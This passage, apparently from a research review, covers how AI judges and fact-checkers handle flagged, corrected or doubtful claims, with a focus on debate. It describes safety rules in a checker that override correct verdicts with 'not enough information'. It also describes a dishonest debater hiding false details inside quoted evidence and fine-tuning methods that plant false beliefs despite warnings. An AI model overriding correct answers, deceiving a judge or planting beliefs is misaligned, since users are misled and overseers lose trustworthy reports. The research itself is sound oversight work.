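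Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5-mini, had full support for 78.3%. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 said that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote supported the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Claude Opus 5 made 401 claims that had a genuine quote but weren't fully supported by it. Of these, 347 added something that wasn't in the quote, as the aspirin claim did, and another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than it was in the quote.

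Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the grading model's judgments, and they agreed with the model about as closely as they agreed with each other. So the low figures probably aren't due to erratic grading. They depend partly on the instructions, since most models improved when the prompt explicitly required quotes to support every point of a claim. Longer sentences also had more unsupported details, but sentence length explained only part of the gap between models.

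Most of the support missing from Claude Opus 5's quotes was elsewhere in the guideline sections it had read. When the researchers had a model search those sections, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A checker that flagged every claim without a fully supporting quote would have flagged 414 of the 658 claims, but the search found full support for at least 316 of those (76%). Such a flag would fairly criticize the quoting, but it would be weak evidence that the claim was false.

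In a debate, a text-matching check would mark almost all of these quotes as verified. A judge who thought the mark covered the whole sentence would accept many unsupported details. A dishonest debater could put the false part of an argument in those details, which the clinical task gave no reason to do.

### Where automated fact-checking goes wrong

A checker that assesses truth can make a mistake even with the right evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* with 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets. They first gave a small model passages chosen with the help of human annotations, so that finding evidence was easy. The model still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had rated true or false. For 33 of these, it had all the evidence the annotators had used.

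The model itself answered "not enough information" in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, it reached a definite verdict, but safety rules in the program replaced that verdict. One rule looked for reporting words so that the checker could confirm who had said what. It blocked a correct verdict on the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. In another case, the model correctly rejected a claim about Labor Day in its reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", although the correct verdict was "refuted".

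These rules were meant to stop the checker from asserting things it couldn't support. They lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 on 100 real-world claims, and had little net effect on claims based on Wikipedia.

The checker became less accurate when it had to search full collections of sources. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on one set of Wikipedia claims, from 74% to 57% on another, and from 65% to 36% on the real-world claims. Most of the loss on Wikipedia came from claims that annotators had rated as lacking enough evidence. With related pages available, the checker usually labeled these claims true or false. Letting it search repeatedly made no clear difference.

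A debate judge who receives "no" instead of "not addressed" faces the same kind of error. Checkers may also be inconsistent. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the checker twice with identical evidence, its verdict changed on 20 of the 293 claims. The study's error rates may not apply to stronger checkers, because most of the study used a model with only 9 billion parameters. But ten models from eight families, some much larger, each answered "not enough information" for some claims that the annotators had rated true or false, at rates from 8% to 38%.

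More capable models also struggle when they must find the evidence themselves. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had examined. They concluded that even models that can reason at length and search the web need carefully selected source material to check political claims reliably.

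### How people respond when the checker errs

An early experiment on AI fact-checks shows that a checker can give many correct answers and still fail to help. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them false, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, others saw ones written by people, and a control group saw none.

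ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on true headlines, confirming three, calling four false and being unsure about 13. Discernment was 4.5 points lower with its fact-checks than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

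The AI's mistakes made people's beliefs less accurate. Belief in true headlines that it called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines on which it gave an uncertain answer rose by 9.12 points, though a result based on two headlines may not generalise.

Readers could have learned something from an unsure verdict if they had known the checker's record. Of the 15 headlines that received one, 13 were true, so a reader who started at even odds should have raised their belief that such a headline was true to 0.87. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the experiment, puts the checker's accuracy at 52% by counting every unsure verdict as wrong. That is a fair measure of how often the checker gave the right answer, but it doesn't show how informative the unsure verdicts were. Participants had no way to know that record, and DeVerna and colleagues report no comparable rise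 in belief for the 13 true headlines with the same verdict.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and later studies of accurate AI checks are more encouraging. In three experiments with 3,978 people, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) found that fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew that AI had helped produce them. This makes it less likely that the name ChatGPT undermined the fact-checks in the earlier experiment.

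In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in headlines before and after questioning a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. Wrong and inconclusive verdicts also changed people's trust, though better models have made harmful verdicts rarer.

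Showing people the evidence may help them notice a bad verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a mix of correct and incorrect AI fact-checks, along with documents they could open. Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also explained its verdict in prose, but returned to them if the explanation seemed flawed.

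Explanations can also make mistakes harder to notice. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using either relevant passages from the source or an explanation written by a model. Both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. A checker in a debate might therefore do better to show the judge the passage that supports a "no" than to argue for the "no". With the penalty, the passage would have shown the judge at once that the Directorate had paid.

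Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias* that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones.

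## Do language models discount a claim that their prompt marks as wrong or doubtful?

A language model judging a debate receives flags as text in its prompt, next to the claims they describe. In the tag-swapping experiment by Khan and colleagues, a model judge gave unverified quotes full weight until the researchers explained the tags in detail. Other experiments have added related marks to prompts, such as corrections, source names and other models' verdicts, and measured how much each changes the answer.

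### Corrected facts

A language model reads text in order. For each word it computes a state, a long list of numbers that represents the word in its context. When it processes later words, it draws on these states through a mechanism called attention, but it doesn't revise them. If a prompt gives a meeting's day as Thursday and then corrects it to Monday, the state for Thursday stays available, and the model will disregard it only if it has learned to.

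*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) is mainly about sentences that lead readers to a wrong first interpretation, but it also tested corrected facts. The 200 test items covered ten kinds of fact, including meeting days, home cities and professions. Each item stated a fact, such as that a meeting was on Thursday, then corrected it and ended with a phrase such as "To confirm, the meeting is on". Ding compared the probabilities of the old and new values as the next word. A model might favour Thursday just because the word had appeared recently, so in the control items the first sentence gave Thursday as the day of a dinner instead of the meeting.

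In eight of nine open models, the odds of the old value relative to the correct one were higher than in the control, by a factor of between $e^{0.56} \approx 1.8$ and $e^{2.26} \approx 9.6$ (a difference in log odds of 0.56 to 2.26 nats).

Even the largest pull may not change the answer. If the odds of Thursday against Monday are 1 to 1,000 in the control, multiplying them by 9.6 gives about 1 to 100, and the model will still nearly always answer Monday. If the odds start at 1 to 5, the same pull makes Thursday the more likely answer. Ding writes that eight of the models "still prefer" the corrected value, but the pull only compares the odds with those in the control, so it can't show which value a model would give.

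A small pull toward Thursday may also be reasonable, because the correction could itself be a mistake, just as readers of the warehouse story could reasonably doubt the retraction. If the correction is wrong, Thursday is the most likely day for the meeting. But a factor of almost ten seems large when the prompt gives no reason to doubt the correction, so the models with the strongest pull probably didn't discount the original claim enough.

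The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the old value was about nine times less likely, relative to the new one, than in the control. Before it was trained to follow instructions, the same model had a pull of 1.35 nats towards the old value. This training can evidently teach a model to discount corrected facts, but it doesn't always, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pull of 1.79 nats. The other seven models had no such training.

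### How the old value reaches the answer

Ding traced the pull by blocking attention between parts of the text. To check the method, Ding blocked attention from the answer to the correction, which increased the pull in all nine models.

In five of the eight models with a pull, the pull didn't shrink when Ding blocked the answer from drawing directly on the old statement. But when Ding blocked all the later text from drawing on that statement, no more than 21% of the pull remained. The words after the statement, including the correction itself, had therefore carried the old value forward. In the other three models, which included the two largest (32 and 70 billion parameters), the answer drew more directly on the old statement, and blocking it from doing so removed at least half the pull.

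So hiding a flagged quote only when the judge gives its verdict could be too late, because the judge's states for the rest of the debate may already depend on the quote. Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than removing the text it corrects.

A variation with the word "Mistake" in front of the old statement is closer to a correction flag. Ding replaced each model's original states for the statement with those it computed after this warning. Between 72% and 108% of the pull remained in the eight models. Replacing the states for the whole text typically left about half of the pull, but the result ranged from none to all. The warning therefore did little to change how the models represented the claim. Most of its benefit must have come from the label itself or from how the models processed the text that followed.

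### Updates during a conversation

In Ding's items the answer comes straight after the correction, but a debate may continue for several rounds after a flag. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight instruction-trained open models in conversations where a user asks for something, such as a booking, and may change a detail later. They built 214 pairs of dialogues. Both dialogues in a pair mentioned the same value at the same point, but a cue at the end determined whether that value still applied or another had replaced it.

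They then hid the value from the model. This lowered the value's log odds by an average of 14.66 when it still applied and by 6.31 when another had replaced it, so by this measure a replaced value kept about 43% of its influence. The gap between the two numbers is good evidence that the models discount replaced values. But the 6.31 doesn't measure error, and the 43% overstates the problem, because a model is unlikely to produce a value it never sees. Hiding the only mention should therefore lower the value's odds even in a model that handles replacements perfectly.

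In a simpler and more informative test of behaviour, the researchers gave the models pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in the final cue. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right value in both dialogues. A model that ignored the cue would choose the same value twice and score zero, while random guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 2.7%, so it almost never followed the cue. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.1%.

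Dokme and Heck also found that in the turn when the user changed a value, all eight models depended more on the mention of the new value than on the old one. Four turns later, this difference had disappeared in four models, and the other four, including one with 32 billion parameters, depended more on the old mention. Larger models therefore don't necessarily avoid this problem.

This resembles the fading of corrections in people, but it doesn't show that the models went back to the old answer. By the fourth turn, other parts of the conversation may have carried the new value, as the later text did in Ding's experiment. Hiding the first mention of the new value would then have less effect, even if the model still used that value.

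### Telling a model to correct errors

A prompt can also warn that some of its contents may be wrong, without marking a particular claim. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added false equations to 400 maths questions, imitating common human mistakes such as a wrong number or operation. They tested whether an instruction to correct misinformation would help, scoring each model only on questions it had answered correctly without the false equations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first column is below 100 because the models' answers varied from run to run.

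| Model | No false equations | False equations | False equations and instruction to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7 | 40.7 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.3 | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.4 | 38.3 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4 | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.2 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.9 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 88.2 | 55.8 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 |

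The warning raised accuracy in five models and lowered it in three. Only the gain for the largest Llama model and the loss for the smallest are well outside the margins of error. Even with the warning, most of the models did much worse than they had without the false equations.

With the warning, the smallest model attempted a correction in 51.5% of cases, up from 2.25%, but almost all of those attempts left errors in place or added new ones. Feng and colleagues found that, overall, models given the instruction corrected the false equations properly in 48.25% of cases, made a faulty correction in 34.75%, and made no correction in 17%.

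Giving the model the right equation worked much better than asking it to find it. When the researchers inserted a true correction as the first step of Llama-3.2-11B's reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 38% to about 77%. The same correction helped less after the model had begun to build on the error. Giving readers of the warehouse story a replacement for the false information also helped, though perhaps for different reasons.

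The researchers also trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the reasoning began with a true correction. This raised its accuracy on questions with false equations from 85.6% to 95.1% without any special instruction, but lowered its accuracy on questions without them from 98.0% to 95.3%.

### Disagreement from other models

Answers from other models can also act as a flag, since six peers that choose (B) in effect mark (A) as wrong. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers without reasons, and answered again.

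In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their initially right answers in the baseline and 62.9% when all six peers agreed on one wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their initially wrong answers in the baseline, and this rose only to 51.5% when all six peers were right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

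The baseline exaggerates this difference because it already favours the right answer. Going from three votes to six is a smaller change than going from one or none to six. The comparison also uses different questions in each direction, and the researchers acknowledge that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder.

If we ignore the baseline, the rates are closer. The models gave up 62.9% of their right answers when the peers were all wrong and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when the peers were all right. When the model and its peers were both wrong, it switched to the peers' wrong answer 56.8% of the time. So the models followed a unanimous group somewhat more than half the time, with only a modest difference between good and bad advice. These averages hide very different models, though:

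| Model | Right answers lost when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Qwen almost always adopted the group's answer and Gemma rarely did. Neither policy is wrong in itself, because the right weight depends on the peers. Six independent peers who are usually right provide much stronger evidence than six copies of one unreliable model. The prompt didn't include this information about the peers, so we can't tell from these rates alone whether a model gave them too much weight.

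Qu and colleagues also gave some peers a title such as "team leader" or "research director". Adding one title to the evenly balanced baseline raised the loss of right answers from 15.6% to 20.6%, a fairly small effect. When they increased the number of titled peers from one to five in another test, the models moved towards the titled peers' answer by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But the untitled peers always gave the opposing answer, so each extra title also added a vote for the titled peers' answer, and much of the shift could come from the size of the majority.

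Asking the models to reason made them less likely to change their answers, but no better at telling good corrections from bad ones. An instruction to think step by step lowered the rate at which they gave up right answers from 63.9% to 36.5% when all the peers were wrong, but it also made them less likely to accept good corrections. (The 63.9% includes trials with titled peers.) Asking them to reflect and revise at the end lowered the rate to 41.2%, but it also cut useful corrections from 52.7% to 33.4% when all the peers were right.

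### Labels or a second look?

Models also change their answers when nobody disagrees with them. Mistral-7B changed 44% of its answers after six peers all said they were unsure. Without a control in which the model simply answers the question again, researchers could mistake such changes for an effect of the peers.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) included this control. Seven judge models from seven companies decided whether each of 600 computer programs was correct. They first judged alone, then saw the other six judges' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning, and judged again. Among the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, the share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the majority verdict rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

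To find out why, Shu repeated the second judgment under other conditions. The table gives the results for the 280 programs that had usable answers in all of these conditions.

| What the judges saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first judgment) | 43.2% |
| A request to look again, without peers | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | about 90% |
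| Real verdicts with reasons | about 94% |

A second look alone produced 79.6% of the rise in agreement, so the other judges' labels were not its main cause. Adding the real verdicts brought the share to 91.5%, and adding the reasons increased unanimity by another 4.3 percentage points.

The verdicts may have influenced which way the judges changed their minds. When judges saw real verdicts, 96.3% of their changes were towards the majority shown. With random verdicts, the figure was still 89.5%. Part of that match could be coincidence. Because 82% of the random verdicts were "correct" and most of the programs really were correct, a judge that simply fixed its own mistakes would often have agreed with the random majority.

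The extra agreement made errors harder to find. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, with no dissent on any of them. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a sample of tests. Trying this with each judge in turn changed 8 of 2,037 verdicts before the debate, all for the better, and none afterwards. The 8 changes involved only two programs, so the benefit was small even before the debate, but a test result that counts as a single vote apparently has to be added before the judges reconsider their verdicts.

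### Does it matter who said it?

A source label can give a reason to doubt a claim even when it doesn't mark the claim as true or false. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. They attributed the two versions to invented sources and measured how the attribution shifted the probability of each answer. Because the facts and sources were fictional, the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about real ones.

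Eleven of the 13 models preferred claims from both government agencies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a claim with any kind of source to one whose source was unavailable. The labels therefore affected the models' preferences without any instruction to use them.

But repetition could override them. When the prompt included a social media user's version twice and a government agency's version once, all 13 models favoured the user's version. The repetition shifted their answers by an average of 30 percentage points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no information. Two copies from different users shifted answers by 34 points. Listing both users above a single copy shifted them by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government agency's version.

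So the models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many sources supported it. If they respond to flagged quotes the same way, repeating a quote could undo some of the flag's effect.

Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped somewhat, but usually not enough to restore the original order of sources. Training was more effective. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the same answer with and without repetition, and also prompted it to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government agency and a social media user, the shift caused by repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The improvement carried over to new kinds of source, since the training had used only newspapers and private individuals.

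### Hearsay

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models with a much weaker mark of doubt. The models read a short description of a scene and estimated the probability that a statement about it was true. They then read a new piece of information that made the statement more or less likely, and estimated the probability again. The prompt introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The study covered 15 combinations of model and settings, each tested on 120 or 240 scenes.

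Information stated as fact moved the models' estimates by an average of 16 to 29 points in the expected direction. In 13 of the 15 cases, the same information reported as hearsay moved them 2.0 to 8.9 points less. The reduction was 5.4 points out of 25.3 for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, 3.1 out of 22.0 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 4.1 out of 26.6 or 28.3 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, depending on how much reasoning it used. Hearsay therefore moved these three models' estimates about 79% to 86% as far as information stated as fact. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor a small Qwen model clearly discounted hearsay.

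Whether these discounts are too small depends on how reliable the unnamed speaker is, and Jhang doesn't say how large they should be. Suppose the speaker is right with probability $q$ and otherwise tells us nothing. If a fact would move an estimate by $s$ points, hearing it from this speaker should move the estimate by $qs$ points. By this rough model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded as if the speaker were right about 86% of the time. That much trust would be reasonable for a friend reporting the weather but far too high for a debater with a reason to lie.

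The models also discounted hearsay unevenly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved in the wrong direction 12.5% of the time with hearsay, compared with 7.9% with stated facts. For gpt-6.1-sol, hearsay in favour of a statement lost about 10% of its effect, while hearsay against it lost about 33%. Jhang noticed this last pattern after seeing the results, and it differed between models, so it needs a separate test. If it holds for debate judges, the same warning of doubt could weaken one side's claims more than the other's.

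### Statistics that can't be right

Sometimes the sign that a claim is doubtful is inside the claim, and the model has to find it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others, and the researchers varied how it presented its estimate, from a bare claim to a plausible method with valid or impossible statistics.

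One impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400 customers. If the company keeps about 75% of its customers, the interval should have a width of roughly

$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points, which is almost 60 times wider.

The models gave the dissenting source more weight when it described a plausible method, and still more when it added valid statistics. Adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% as large an increase as adding valid ones. The impossible statistics should have been a reason to trust the source less, but the models mostly missed or ignored the problem.

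The models could often spot the impossible interval. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the claim about customers on its own, it identified the problem every time. In the group chat, it questioned the interval in its reasoning in only 15.4% of cases, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the source. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%. The dissenting source gave 49%, and the others averaged about 82%. In the solo review, Opus was explicitly asked to check the statistics, so the different instructions could explain part of the gap.

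Pradhan and Goley then added instructions to the group chat. The most detailed was a checklist of the exact faults to look for. The table shows how much weight the model gave the dissenting source, from 0 (it followed the other sources) to 1 (it adopted the dissenter's estimate).

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
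| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The paper describes the effect of such instructions as blanket scepticism, because every model that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less to valid ones. That is a drawback, but discernment still improved, since the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 gave valid statistics almost as much weight as before. The smaller gains may be due to chance, and the three models that responded least to the checklist hardly reduced the weight they gave impossible statistics or even increased it.

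A less specific instruction to verify the statistics and flag inconsistencies widened the gap to 0.20 in Opus 4.5 but had little effect on most of the other models. A general request to think critically did not help. The checklist is unrealistic because its author must know the faults in advance, but a checker that examines each claim could provide the same information. The result is therefore somewhat encouraging for flags that name a specific defect.

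### Larger and newer models

The results on hearsay are the safest to apply to current frontier models, since Jhang tested models released only months before the strongest now available. They show that even a mild change of wording still affects how much weight a model gives a claim. The models Pradhan and Goley tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older but much closer to the frontier than those in most of the other studies.

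We can learn little about a frontier judge from how often small models followed their peers. Qu and colleagues tested four models of similar size, and the share of right answers the models gave up when the group was wrong ranged from 18% to 96%. Among Shu's seven judges, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing its peers, while GPT-4o-mini changed 24.1%. Anyone who wants to use a model as a judge would need to test that model.

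Scale helps with some tasks but not all. Larger models were better at choosing between an old and an updated value, and the largest Llama model gained most from the instruction to correct errors. But in Ding's experiment, the pull towards a value that had been corrected was 1.65 nats in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.88 in a 70-billion-parameter one. Neither model had instruction training, and Ding measured the next word without letting them reason first. A frontier model that reasons before it answers would probably get the day of the meeting right, but the old value could still affect it in a close case, where a small pull is enough to change the verdict.

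Ding needed access to the models' internal states, and Schuster and colleagues needed exact probabilities, so both used only open models. Researchers outside the companies can still test the behaviour of closed models by changing a flag and comparing the answers, as Jhang did with the wording. They could also tell the model how often the checker is wrong. None of these eight studies did so, so they can't show whether a model would give less weight to a flag from a less accurate checker.

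## What does a model learn from training on claims marked false?

A flag in a prompt affects only the conversation it appears in, because it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Training on flagged text does change the weights, and the model later answers questions without the text or the flag in its prompt. This could happen in AI debate if developers trained judges or debaters on old transcripts in which some quotes are tagged as unverified.

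A model that treats a claim as false when the prompt flags it won't necessarily do so after training on the flagged claim. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared giving models matched information in a prompt and through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts). It found that models can generalise more flexibly from the prompt.

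### Thousands of warnings, almost no effect

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents that treated it as true, including Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. They then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was entirely made up. In a stronger version, they also put warnings immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

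The researchers trained a separate copy of a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on each claim. They then asked it 50 questions about the claim, including open-ended questions, fill-in-the-gap sentences and questions meant to reveal whether the model was only repeating the documents. The table shows the average share of answers that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief in the claim |
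|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

Training on the documents with warnings raised belief in the claims only about 4% less than training on them without warnings, and repeating the warnings around every sentence made little difference. But the same model mostly rejected the claims when the flagged documents were in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings. Mayne and colleagues call this failure in training "negation neglect". They also found it in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model.

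More precise flags also failed, including labelling some documents as fiction and telling the model that other claims had a 3% chance of being true. In the smaller Qwen model, belief in the claims rose from 12.0% to more than 97% with every kind of label the researchers tried.

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) repeated part of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, using two of the same claims and two new sets of invented people and things. The model treated the content as false about 9% of the time after training on documents with warnings and about 15% of the time after training on documents without them, so the warnings gave no overall benefit.

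### Earlier tests with disclaimers

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already seen a milder version of the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 40,000 documents per claim and sorted the claims by plausibility. The most egregious claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, contradicted basic knowledge. More plausible ones included a false account of how Roman concrete repairs itself and an invented story about a golfer rejecting a rival league.

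Some documents began with a one-sentence disclaimer that they had been inserted into the training data to make models believe something false. Others also listed the false details. Both disclaimers reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. A more eye-catching disclaimer, calling the document a fake from "Makebelievistan", did no better. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false.

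Mayne and colleagues found high belief even in Sheeran's gold medal, but that claim is about a recent event and doesn't conflict with any law of nature, so it may be easier to instill in a model than a new law of gravity. Mayne and colleagues also used different models and changed how they generated documents to make claims more convincing, so the two studies don't necessarily disagree about outlandish claims.

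### Why training ignores the warning

In this kind of training, the model predicts each word of a document from the words before it. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the word at position $t$. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, and it doesn't depend on whether the text is true. A model can lower it by learning that Sheeran won the race. It can also lower it by learning that documents with this sort of warning go on to describe Sheeran winning the race. Only the second solution leaves the model's beliefs about the world intact.

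Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to predict flagged documents without believing their claim, in this case that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They mixed the documents with 150 questions whose answers denied the claim or didn't mention it. The model learned to deny the eruption and still predicted new flagged documents as well as a model trained without the questions (loss fell from 2.00 to 1.12 in both cases). When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose.

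So the model could represent the claim as false and still predict the documents just as well, but ordinary training moved it away from that solution. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to settle on one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. This describes the result well but only partly explains it, because they don't know where the bias comes from.

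### What does carry over

Plain denials worked much better than warnings. When Mayne and colleagues generated documents with the negation inside the sentence, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one of the two claims they tested and 7% for the other, which was that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was a dentist. The model denied this when asked open questions but still tended to write "dentist" when it filled in gaps. Training on thousands of denials had apparently linked his name to the word. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, belief fell to 1.6%.

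Warnings that also gave the correct fact, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, helped, but less. Belief averaged 39.9% with these warnings and was highest for the more plausible claims. In the warehouse experiments with human readers, giving a replacement cause also worked better than a retraction alone.

Slocum and colleagues prevented belief completely by training the model on conversations instead of documents and starting each one with an instruction that listed the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suggest the model had learned the claims as part of a role. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents lowered belief but didn't eliminate it for every kind of claim.

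A simpler explanation may be that when the prompt already contains the claim, the model can copy it from there and has less need to store it in its weights. In a short experiment outside their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and didn't train the model to predict that paragraph. The model learned to write whole documents about the claim without coming to believe it. But a summary of the claim isn't always enough, because one of the disclaimers that failed in the study by Slocum and colleagues contained such a summary.

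Penman tested two ways to build the flag into the training process instead of the text. In the first, the model trained on the documents while learning to match the answers of a copy whose prompt explained that the content was fictional. It then treated two of the claims from *Negation Neglect* as false at least 90% of the time. The second method, called Goggles, uses small networks that alter the weight changes as the model trains. Once these networks were trained, Penman used them with new documents that contained no warnings, and the model treated the content as false 76% to 94% of the time. Both methods are promising, but Penman tested them only on a model with 8 billion parameters, and Goggles took about 190 hours of processor time to train for one model and one kind of flag.

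### Objections to the findings

Readers of *Negation Neglect* have pointed out that models know Harry Potter isn't real, despite reading a great deal of text that treats him as real. If models always ignored signs of fiction, they should be much more confused. Mayne and colleagues reply that many other documents plainly describe him as a character in books and films, which is closer to the wording that worked. Together, these points suggest that negation neglect depends on what else the model reads about the subject.

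The experiments also differ from a model's original training. They repeat one claim thousands of times, use larger weight changes, and train a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Varying the size of the add-on made no difference, but Mayne and colleagues agree that someone should test smaller weight changes and a wider mix of documents. Until then, we can't assume the effect is as strong in original training.

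Another objection is that a firm denial can be evidence for a claim. Someone who reads thousands of denials that Sheeran won an Olympic race might suspect that some people believe he did. This could justify a small rise in belief, but hardly a rise to 88.6%. The objection also can't explain why "the following is false" failed while "did not" worked, since both deny the same thing.

Perhaps models haven't been trained on enough flagged documents to learn what the flags mean. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give some support to this idea. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a special tag at the start of the prompt. They then put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them as its own knowledge, without mentioning where they came from. The rate rose from 9% in the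 original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

A model can therefore learn a general meaning for a tag if training covers enough claims. But the model learned from this tag to accept claims rather than reject them. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of such training with warnings and got mixed or negative results.

The researchers also looked informally for negation neglect outside the laboratory, in retracted scientific papers. In some cases a model repeated a paper's findings when asked about the subject, but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper itself. Similarly, people can report that a claim was retracted and still use it to explain events. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model may have been trained on copies of the paper from before its retraction.

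### Correct answers, wrong decisions

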